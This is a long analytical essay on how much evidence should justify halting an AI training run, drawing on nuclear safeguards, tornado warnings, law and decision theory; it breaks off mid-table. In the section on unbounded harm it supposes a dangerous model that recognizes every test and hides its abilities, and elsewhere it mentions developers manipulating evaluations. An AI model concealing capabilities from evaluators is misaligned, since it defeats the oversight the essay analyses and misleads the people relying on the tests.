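Fines are also limited because a company can't pay more than it owns, and it is hard to make a powerful government pay anything. It may be easier to raise the chance of discovering violations. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting inspectors in laboratories and data centers, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have access much like an employee's, so that they can report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in this way. Amodei reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November 2026.

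The other approach is to make a halt less costly for a developer that reports a problem. If the developer could move its chips to other work and get a prompt retest, L might fall to $250 million, which would halve the fine needed to discourage concealment.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies similar reasoning to governments. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks that perfect verification is impossible and that an agreement should aim to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better strategy. The warning signs Wagman suggests include development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing, and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Acting on those signs would reduce the advantage of hiding a dangerous capability.

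### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Even if developers are honest, a low threshold will produce needless halts, which may make governments less willing to enforce the next halt. The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms, meaning no tornado arrives in the area and period covered by the warning.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression on tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 to separate the effect of false alarms from other influences on casualties. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

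The study measured casualties but did not observe how people responded to warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on telephone interviews with 804 people soon after 17 tornadoes or warnings. For each increase of ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds that someone took any protective action fell by about 18%, and the odds that they took shelter fell by about 39%.

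The interviews don't fit well with the obvious explanation, that people stop believing warnings after hearing too many false alarms. Most counties had false-alarm ratios above 50%, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms as a 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. After controlling for other factors, a county's actual ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

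A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with five years of warning records. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false, which may have reduced the variation in the data. The study also relied on people's own reports of what they had done.

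Missed dangers can damage trust too. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service. The record for volcanoes is similar. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* recounts that later observers considered the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, even though the feared eruption never came. The failure to warn people before Colombia's Nevado del Ruiz erupted in 1985 still draws criticism.

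US forecasters have nevertheless moved toward fewer false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning", and Simmons defended the change. But in their 2009 study, Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of notice affected casualties by about the same amount, so they thought the weather service could not reduce casualties by lowering the threshold, which would detect more tornadoes but cause more false alarms, or by raising it.

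The same thing could happen with halts. Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of dangerous models that evaluators catch from 60% to 80%, but governments grow tired of needless halts and enforce only 70% of all halts, down from 95%. The share of dangerous models stopped would fall from 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% to 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%, despite the extra needless halts.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over from tornado warnings, which advise millions of people, to a halt, which is an order to one company. People who operate monitoring systems are a closer comparison. Safety engineers often set alarms to react to the slightest irregularity, and *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that operators who experience many false alarms respond more slowly or less often. An evaluator who has seen fifty harmless models flagged may examine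 the next one less carefully.

Describing the finding accurately would help. The volcano study suggests presenting alerts as statements of elevated risk, as fire-danger ratings do, because people lose confidence when a prediction fails. Saying that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, rather than that it is dangerous, would remain reasonable even if the model turned out to be harmless.

### How nuclear inspectors choose their error rates

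The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with a similar problem. Its inspectors check that countries aren't secretly moving nuclear material from power stations and fuel plants into weapons. They compare how much material a plant should have with how much they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Measurements are never exact, so some material will seem to be missing even when none has been diverted.

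The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need to make one bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. The agency usually sets the false-alarm probability at 5% or less, to limit how many discrepancies inspectors have to investigate. It has traditionally aimed for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where it wants high assurance, and accepted as little as a 20% chance where it needs less assurance.

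Those aims can conflict when measurements are poor. The table shows what happens if a plant's measurement errors follow a bell curve, inspectors accept a 5% false-alarm rate, and someone has taken 8 kg of plutonium.

| Typical measurement error (standard deviation) | Apparent loss that sets off an alarm | Chance of detecting the missing 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 99% |
| 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 64% |
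| 20 kg | 33 kg | 11% |

A large plant that handles tonnes of plutonium could easily have a measurement error of 20 kg. To have a 90% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss, inspectors would have to accept false alarms from 81% of measurements taken when nothing is missing. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and more frequent measurements. Evaluators of AI models would likewise do better to improve a weak test, or add another, than to keep changing its pass mark.

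The IAEA treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as an accusation. Inspectors check the records for mistakes, measure the material again and ask the operator for an explanation. If they can't resolve the discrepancy, the director general can take it to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The IAEA can use a fairly sensitive alarm because most false alarms end with some extra work and no public finding.

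The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board may report a country to the UN Security Council if inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. This rule is in the agency's standard agreement with countries that have no nuclear weapons, and it doesn't require proof that the country diverted anything. The Board must consider how much assurance the inspections provided and give the country a chance to respond. Most countries have accepted by treaty a standard that allows action when a violation can't be ruled out.

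Samples taken in North Korea in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's Board reported the case to the UN Security Council. The refusal to provide evidence helped to justify the report, much as a missing capability test could justify halting a training run. But the report did not stop the weapons program, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

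The IAEA's percentages describe how well its test performs, as a drug trial's error rates do, not how likely a particular country is to be cheating. The agency can therefore apply the same test to friendly and hostile governments without saying how likely it thinks either is to cheat.

### Who should decide, and how could a rival abuse the rule?

In the nuclear system, inspectors establish the facts and governments decide what to do about them. This separation protects the inspectors from some political pressure, but governments can take many times longer to act than an AI training run might last. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in August 2002, and the IAEA's Board of Governors did not formally find the country in breach of its obligations until September 2005, by a vote of 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions.

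For AI, a technical panel could order the initial halt if a model reached an agreed test score, and a political body could then lift it. The voting rule would matter as much as the panel's standard of proof. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can demand a surprise inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection needs 30 votes from a council of 51. A request supported by half the council would therefore lead to an inspection under the chemical treaty but not under the nuclear one.

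The judges' incentives also matter. Kaplow warns that officials whose careers depend on their success rate may pursue only the strongest cases. An evaluator who was denied promotion after every needless halt would apply a higher threshold than the agreement specified, and perhaps nobody would notice until a dangerous model got through.

A rival has the opposite incentive, because a halt would help it catch up, and a low threshold would let it cause one with little evidence. Kaplow mentions that some people make a similar complaint about competition law, arguing that most predatory pricing lawsuits come from less efficient companies that object to tough but legal competition. Wagman thinks it is fair to ask whether AI companies' calls for everyone to slow down also serve their competitive interests.

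Part of the solution is to give a rival's complaint only as much weight as the evidence justifies. If a competitor would complain about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones, its complaint has a likelihood ratio of just 1.5. That would raise a 0.5% probability of danger to 0.75%, which is still below a 1% threshold. But it would raise 0.8% to 1.2%, so a complaint could halt a model already close to the threshold. An agreement could prevent this by making a complaint trigger an immediate independent test and allowing only the test result to trigger a halt.

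Existing treaties also discourage frivolous accusations. Under the test-ban treaty, a country that makes an abusive request may have to pay for the preparations and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both the accuser and the accused from the vote on whether to stop an inspection. It also lets the inspected country cover sensitive equipment, which would matter for AI because a rival might request an inspection mainly to learn how a model works. But these protections may not be what prevented abuse. No country requested a surprise inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments may be too reluctant to accuse each other.

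Governments could also misuse a halt trigger against domestic companies. Kaplow thinks a high standard of proof can be especially valuable when officials want to attack a political opponent, because they can concentrate their resources on one target or even fabricate evidence. But nobody can identify those cases in advance, so the high standard would have to cover honest cases too. Protecting developers from dishonest officials this way would let training continue on more of the models that are dangerous. Developers could get much of the same protection from a right to a repeat test within days, conducted by a second panel that their own government did not appoint. The run would stay halted in the meantime.

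## What if the harm has no clear limit or the probability cannot be estimated?

As a missed capability becomes more harmful, the decision threshold approaches zero. The table shows this by increasing the harm in the earlier invented example, where a $2 billion halt averts half of the harm. The last column is based on the earlier test, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. That column also assumes a 5% prior and independent test results.

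| Harm from a dangerous model left running | Decision threshold | Clean results in a row needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 250 (0.4%) | 2 |
| $1,000 trillion | 1 in 250,000 | 7 |
| $1,000,000 trillion | 1 in 250 million | 11 |

Eleven tests of the same model are never fully independent. Suppose one dangerous model in a thousand recognizes every test and hides what it can do. Even if the tests were otherwise perfect, a clean record would leave about a 1 in 19,000 chance of danger. That risk is low enough to clear the model in the first row, but no amount of testing could clear it in the other two. In those cases, the evaluator would have to halt every run whatever the results.

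Counting future generations lowers the threshold much further. If humanity would otherwise last another billion years, with 10 billion people born each century, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. If a needless halt were as bad as a million deaths and a justified one halved the risk, the threshold would be 1 in 50 billion. This is the most serious objection to setting a standard of proof by the harm each error would do, because the method is supposed to determine how much evidence a halt needs, and here almost any suspicion is enough.

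### Pascal's Mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days in exchange for one, and because he believes in maximizing expected value, he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had given a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more days.

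An opponent of a training run who couldn't show that a danger was likely could use the same trick by describing a worse catastrophe instead. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the trick harder to dismiss by replacing the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future. Even buying a stranger a pint has some infinitesimal chance of affecting that future.

Early in the dialogue, Pascal has a good defense. He gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres, but thinks the man much less likely to repay 20,000. If the probability falls faster than the promise grows, bigger promises are worth less. Suppose a capability has a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and a 0.01% chance of causing $100 trillion. The larger disaster adds only a tenth as much to the expected harm as the smaller one. But nobody has shown that the probabilities of AI disasters fall this quickly as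 the disasters get worse.

Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to hold that any modest but certain benefit is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts this view because the alternatives seem worse. Someone who rejects it may, for instance, have to let today's choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which those choices cannot affect. Wilkinson also distrusts our intuitions about small chances. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

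Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of these arguments work only against implausible versions of the moderate view, and that the rest also pose problems for fanatics. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for errors in his estimates of expected value.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, holds that a rational person may give tiny chances of disaster a lot of weight or rather little, but may not go to either extreme. Ignoring small risks altogether is a mistake because they can add up over many training runs. A regulator who disregarded any risk of 0.1% or less could approve 1,000 runs that each carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

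A 1% threshold is far higher than Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion, and homeowners routinely insure against fires that are less than 1% likely each year. The objection matters for a halt agreement when the reasoning behind its 1% threshold would equally justify a threshold of one in a billion.

### Gravity discounted by improbability

American judges once adopted a formula much like this one. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), eleven leaders of the American Communist Party appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court against their convictions for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Earlier cases allowed the state to punish such speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". Learned Hand, a judge in their previous appeal, took this to mean that courts should weigh "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" (p × H) against the restriction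 on speech needed to avoid it (C).

Four of the eight justices who took part adopted Hand's formula, and two more voted with them to uphold the convictions. But the four never said how improbable a revolution was. They reasoned that even a doomed attempt would do great damage, so they refused to make the "probability of success" the criterion. According to vLex's *Dennis v. United States*, the government had presented no evidence that the defendants had created a present danger of revolution. Justice Douglas complained in dissent that the record contained nothing on how many Communists there were or how far they had infiltrated the police, the armed services and the power plants. He thought the state should not restrict speech without "plain and objective proof" of imminent danger.

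The Court therefore decided the case almost entirely on the gravity of the evil, even though the formula also required a probability. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, the Supreme Court has never overruled the decision, but later cases, most notably *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), replaced Hand's test with a standard of imminent lawlessness. A halt trigger doesn't punish anyone for political speech, so its drafters have less reason to wait until the danger is imminent. They could still address Douglas's complaint by requiring evaluators to record how probable they think the danger is and their evidence for that estimate.

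### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that al-Qaeda's leaders had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist in Afghanistan. The journalist Ron Suskind described Cheney's reaction in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our ...". Suskind, quoted in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, thought this made "mere suspicion" the standard for action.

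Cheney's doctrine resembles a 1% halt threshold, but it treats a small chance as a certainty, which removes the probability from the calculation. Suppose a response has a downside of 5 units and would prevent 100 units of harm if the danger were real. At a probability of 1%, the expected benefit is 1 unit, so the response isn't worthwhile. Someone following Cheney would compare 100 with 5 and act. A 1% threshold makes sense only if the downside of acting is no more than a hundredth of the harm it would prevent.

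In the London Review of Books in 2008, Jeremy Waldron used the invasion of Iraq to show where the doctrine could lead. The United States invaded because Saddam Hussein might have had weapons of mass destruction, but he had none. The war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis and led to sectarian violence.

But Iraq is a poor test of a 1% threshold. Waldron points out that very few people who suspected Iraq had such weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%. They might have said one in five or one in three, so a 20% threshold could have permitted the invasion too. Washington Monthly also observed that the Bush administration didn't treat every 1% threat as a certainty. The larger mistakes were overestimating the danger and neglecting the harm the response would do.

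The first mistake shows a risk of using a "cannot rule out" standard. According to the *Case Study* from the WMD Commission's official inquiry, intelligence analysts started from a reasonable hypothesis, but it "hardened into a presumption" and they began to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraq tried to buy aluminum tubes, most agencies concluded that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, yet analysts treated the rocket explanation as a cover story.

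An evaluator could similarly read a high test score as proof of danger and a clean result as proof that the model was hiding its abilities. Both can't be right. Before a test, the average of the probabilities it might lead to, weighted by how likely each result is, has to equal the prior. In the earlier example, 13.5% of models get a flag, which means a 30% chance of danger, and 86.5% get a clean result, which means 1.2%:

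(0.135 × 30%) + (0.865 × 1.2%) = about 5%.

If a flag on a test raises the probability of danger, a clean result on the same test must lower it, even if we suspect the model is hiding something. That suspicion can make the drop small.

### Keeping the threshold above zero

A drafter could cap the harm that evaluators are allowed to count. In the invented example, a 1% threshold would require a cap of $400 billion. Amodei's estimate for a hijacked internet was already in the hundreds of billions, so under this cap the death of everyone alive would count as little worse than that. If we instead assume that each of 8 billion people would lose 40 years of life, and value each year at the $250,000 that Jones uses for Americans, the cap becomes $80,000 trillion and the threshold falls to 1 in 20 million. A cap prevents anyone from raising the stakes after a test comes out clean, but if it is a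 fair estimate of the worst harm, it may still leave a threshold that no test can meet.

Alternatively, the agreement could require some minimum of evidence before anyone compares costs, such as a test result or an incident involving a similar model. This would exclude a mugger who has only a story. A missing test has to count as meeting the requirement, or developers will avoid testing. The agreement also shouldn't ignore all probabilities below some figure, because people could then divide a danger into pieces small enough to ignore. If a model had a 0.3% chance of having each of five dangerous capabilities, a rule that ignored anything below 0.5% would exclude all five, although the chance of at least one would be about 1.5% if they were independent.

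The most effective reply is to count the catastrophes that a halt might cause. Let q be the added chance that halting brings about a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, perhaps because a reckless rival takes the lead. The expected cost of halting is then C + qH, and halting pays when

p × e × H > C + qH, or p > C / (eH) + q / e.

As H grows, the first term shrinks toward zero but the second doesn't change. If q is 0.1% and the halt averts half the harm, the threshold never falls below 0.2%, however large the harm is. The harm is a factor on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out even if it is unlimited.

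q is at least as hard to estimate as p, and opponents of halts can use the mugger's trick too. If they persuade an evaluator that stopping a run has a 5% chance of letting a reckless dictator take over the world, the threshold rises above 10%. That might be a fair worry about a long worldwide pause that only one side observes, but it is far less plausible for a few weeks' delay to one model.

The same rules should therefore apply to both errors. If a treaty caps the harm from a missed capability, or requires a test result before counting it, the treaty should apply a comparable cap and standard of evidence to the harm from a halt. Cheney's doctrine fails this requirement. Invading Iraq surely had at least a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, so officials would have had to treat that as a certainty too, and both invade and stay out. Multiplying each harm by its probability avoids the contradiction.

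### Can anyone defend the probabilities?

All these replies need numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has good ones for human extinction caused by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with data on small ones. There is no comparable record of extinction by AI and no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

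These judgments vary widely. In a tournament in late 2022, forecasters and AI experts spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate among AI experts was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures close to zero.

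A good forecasting record doesn't show whose estimates of rare events are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million predictions to show reliably that the first was better. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters. They conclude that a government can't use these estimates to justify expensive restrictions to its citizens, and should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

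Aryeh Englander, in a comment on AI Snake Oil, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They examine only reasons why estimates of the risk might be too high, on the grounds that people who want to restrict freedom should bear the burden of proof. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate. Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful for policy.

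The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported in 2025 that both groups had underestimated AI progress in some of their shorter-term predictions, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts, although people who predict AI test scores well may still be wrong about extinction.

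For a halt trigger, the criticism applies more to estimates of the harm than to estimates of the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Evaluators can estimate that probability by testing the model and comparing it with its predecessors, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasts of AI milestones are useful. It is much harder to say whether a model that can hack hospitals would ever cause a global disaster, and H depends on that judgment. A drafter could base the threshold on smaller harms that are easier to estimate. For example, if a $2 billion halt would avert half the damage from a $400 billion cyberattack, the drafter can justify a 1% threshold without estimating the risk of extinction.

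The decision to halt doesn't require a precise probability. If the threshold for halting is 1% and evaluators' estimates for a model range from 2% to 20%, every estimate justifies a halt. Their disagreement affects the decision only when the range includes the threshold.

### When a safety argument may be wrong

Very low estimates have a problem of their own. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discuss the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They point out that an argument for a tiny risk may itself contain a mistake. The overall probability of disaster is

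(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand contains a serious error, and the risk in those cases is 1 in 100. The risk from such errors alone is then 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the reported figure, so the quality of the argument matters far more than the figure it produces.

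For a model with a 20% prior, suppose a developer presents a safety case that would reduce the probability of danger to 0.1% if it is sound. If there is a 10% chance that the case is worthless, the overall probability is

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 20%) = about 2.1%,

and the model fails a 1% threshold. With a 5% prior, the result would be about 0.6% and the model would pass. No developer could meet a threshold of one in a million this way unless its safety cases almost never contained serious mistakes. Such a threshold amounts to a ban on training, and negotiators who want a ban should write one openly.

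An argument that a model is dangerous may be flawed too. But if the prior probability of danger is 5% and a report estimates it at 50%, a 10% chance that the report is worthless lowers the estimate only to 45.5%. The possibility of error changes very small probabilities much more than moderate ones.

### Choosing without a probability

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Maximin, short for "maximize the minimum", picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret compares each outcome with the best one achievable in the same circumstances, and picks the choice whose largest possible shortfall, or regret, is smallest.

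The figures below are for the $2 billion halt that would avert half of a $1 trillion harm. They are losses in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| | Model is dangerous | Model is harmless | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 502 (0) | 2 (2) | 502 | 2 |
| Continue | 1,000 (498) | 0 (0) | 1,000 | 498 |

Both rules favor halting. The regret is $2 billion for a needless halt and $498 billion for a missed capability, so minimax regret leads to a halt. It would still do so if halting cost anything less than $250 billion, the point at which the two regrets are equal. Minimax regret therefore gives the same answer as the threshold formula with the probability of danger fixed at 50%. Under either rule, a clean test changes nothing unless it rules out danger completely. The rules may suit a new kind of model that nobody knows how to test, but they would make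 routine testing pointless.

Now suppose that halting might let a reckless rival cause another $1 trillion of harm, whether or not the halted model was dangerous. The worst loss from halting rises to $1,502 billion, and the greatest regret to $1,002 billion. Both rules now favor continuing, even if the chance of the rival's disaster is one in a billion. A rule that ignores probabilities is therefore just as vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, because describing a bad enough outcome can reverse the decision.

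The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks maximin is usually a terrible rule for regulators. In *Maximin* (2020), he allows that it can be reasonable if the worst case is fairly likely, or so bad that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would favor preventing it. In those two situations, maximin adds nothing to the threshold formula. He says it can also be reasonable when catastrophes are more likely than a normal bell curve would suggest, or when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Even then, he urges caution about using it if preventing the worst case would be very expensive or would sacrifice enormous benefits. A brief, cheap halt for an untestable model could meet these conditions, but an indefinite ban would be much harder to justify this way.

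### Is the precautionary principle coherent?

The precautionary principle is the idea that regulators should act against a serious danger without waiting for scientific certainty. Many environmental laws and treaties contain some version of it, and a rule that halts a training run on a low standard of proof is also a version. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Cass Sunstein warns of "substitute risks", the dangers that a precaution creates or makes worse. A regulator who delays a drug to avoid side effects may leave patients to die of the disease. If the principle forbids every serious risk, it can forbid both approving the drug and delaying it.

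The philosopher Martin Peterson makes a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). Under his simplest version of the principle, an act is preferable if it is less likely to end in a given catastrophe. Peterson proves that this rule can't be combined with a few modest requirements for rational choice. One is that a small enough change in the chance of catastrophe can be balanced by a change in the chance of some lesser harm. Anyone who always gives priority to avoiding catastrophe has to reject such trades, and would have to give up trillions of dollars to reduce a risk of extinction from 1 in a billion to 0.9 in a billion.

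Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, defends a more flexible version in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a precaution must be proportional to the danger, which requires it to be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the reasoning used to justify it doesn't also forbid it, and efficient if it has the least serious drawbacks of the consistent options. Since this version doesn't rank acts only by their chance of catastrophe, it avoids the conflict in Peterson's simplest case.

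Applied consistently, a careless "cannot rule out" standard would justify both halting a run and continuing it. If evaluators may halt a run because they can't rule out that it leads to catastrophe, the developer can reply that the evaluators can't rule out a catastrophe caused by the halt either. The evaluators then need to demand better evidence for both claims until the evidence supports only one conclusion. It would favor a halt if, for example, tests showed that the model can break into well-defended networks and the developer could name no rival close enough to benefit from a month's delay.

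Efficiency requires trying cheaper precautions before a halt. In the earlier example, $50 million of filters and better security would avert 40% of the harm, while a $2 billion halt would avert 50%. A regulator following Steel would choose the filters if the remaining danger was acceptable. But to judge what is acceptable, the regulator must again compare costs and probabilities, if only roughly.

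## Should a short halt need less proof than a long one?

A two-week halt costs much less than a halt of several months, so a single threshold of proof can't suit both. A short halt also gives evaluators time to test the model, and the results may show that a longer halt is unnecessary. Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient now, wait, or order a test.

### Treat, test or leave alone

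Doctors want more certainty before they give a harsher treatment. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains, they may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when the patient probably has something else. Before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, they want to be almost certain it is cancer. The therapeutic threshold, the medical version of p*, is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

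Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of a test, which splits the single threshold into two. If the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor does nothing. If it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats immediately. Between the two, the doctor orders the test and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

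*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a medical test is useful only if its result could change the decision, and the same is true of capability tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how to calculate a testing threshold and a test-treatment threshold from the therapeutic threshold and the test's likelihood ratios. If the test is free and harmless, the testing threshold is the pre-test probability of disease at which a positive result would only just justify treatment, and the test-treatment threshold is the pre-test probability at which a negative result would only just justify not treating.

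We can do the same for the invented $2 billion halt that averts half of a $1 trillion harm. Its threshold is 0.4%, or odds of 1 to 249. The earlier capability test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8 and a clean result has one of 2/9. Dividing the threshold odds by each ratio gives

- testing threshold: (1 / 249) / 8 = 1 / 1,992, or about 0.05%;
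- test-halt threshold: (1 / 249) / (2 / 9) = 9 / 498, or about 1.8%.

The evaluator should let training continue without a test if the model's probability of danger is 0.03%, because even a flag from the test would leave that probability below 0.4%. At 3%, the evaluator should halt the run without waiting for a test, since the probability would stay above 0.4% even after a clean result.

### What is a two-week stop worth?

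The cost of stopping a run to test it narrows this range. Suppose the $2 billion halt lasts 20 weeks and costs $100 million a week. The evaluator could instead stop the run for two weeks, at a cost of $200 million, and test the model. If the test flags the model, the halt continues for the other 18 weeks; otherwise, training resumes.

The expected losses, in billions of dollars and leaving out the harm that no halt could avert, are

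- continuing without a test: 500p;
- halting for 20 weeks: 2;
- stopping to test: 0.2 + 1.8 × (0.1 + 0.7p) + 0.2p × 500.

In the last line, 0.2 is the cost of the two weeks in billions of dollars. The bracket is the chance of a flag, and a flag would add the $1.8 billion cost of the remaining weeks. The final term accounts for the one dangerous model in five that the test misses. The line adds up to about 0.38 + 101p.

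| Probability of danger | Continue | Stop for two weeks and test | Halt for 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $0.25 billion | $0.43 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.4% | $2 billion | $0.79 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion | $1.39 billion | $2 billion |
| 3% | $15 billion | $3.42 billion | $2 billion |

The two-week stop has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between about 0.1% and 1.6%. It is therefore justified at a quarter of the probability that would justify a 20-week halt if no test were available.

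At a probability of 0.4%, the evaluator expects to lose $2 billion whether training continues or halts for 20 weeks. Seeing the test result before deciding would reduce that loss by about $1.4 billion, a benefit economists call the value of information. Waiting two weeks for the result costs roughly $0.2 billion, so the short halt saves about $1.2 billion on average.

These figures treat the test's accuracy as fixed. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this assumption leads doctors to test too little. Many tests produce a score, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Suppose the evaluators use a stricter pass mark, so that the test flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. At a 3% probability of danger, the test was useless with the old pass mark, but with the stricter one, stopping to test has an expected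 loss of about $1.5 billion, compared with $2 billion for halting immediately.

The calculation also leaves out the option of testing the model while training continues. This is often possible, because a developer can save a copy of the weights and give it to evaluators. The stop is then worthwhile only if the extra two weeks of training would themselves be dangerous. At a probability of 0.4%, a dangerous model would have to do about $56 billion of the avertable harm in those two weeks. This is conceivable for a model that is already running code and attacking networks, but much less so for one whose danger comes from what criminals could do with it after release.

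### Waiting for enough evidence

Evaluators rarely get all their evidence from one test. They can decide when to stop testing by using a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each new result, they multiply the likelihood ratios of all the results so far. They judge the model dangerous if the product rises to an upper boundary, clear it if the product falls to a lower one, and keep testing while it stays between the two.

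The boundaries depend on how often the evaluators are willing to be wrong. Let a be the permitted share of harmless models that they halt, and b the permitted share of dangerous models that they miss. They would then find danger in a share 1 − b of dangerous models and a share a of harmless ones, so evidence strong enough for that finding should be about (1 − b) / a times as probable from a dangerous model. They would clear a share b of dangerous models and 1 − a of harmless ones. The usual boundaries, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) sets them out, are therefore

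- find danger at a likelihood ratio of (1 − b) / a;
- clear the model at a likelihood ratio of b / (1 − a).

Suppose an agreement allows halting 20% of harmless models but missing only 0.1% of dangerous ones. Declaring a model dangerous then requires a likelihood ratio of 0.999 / 0.2, or about 5 to 1 in favor of danger. Clearing it requires a ratio of 0.8 / 0.001, or 800 to 1 in favor of safety.

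| Permitted needless halts | Permitted misses | Evidence needed to find danger | Evidence needed to clear the model |
|---|---|---|---|
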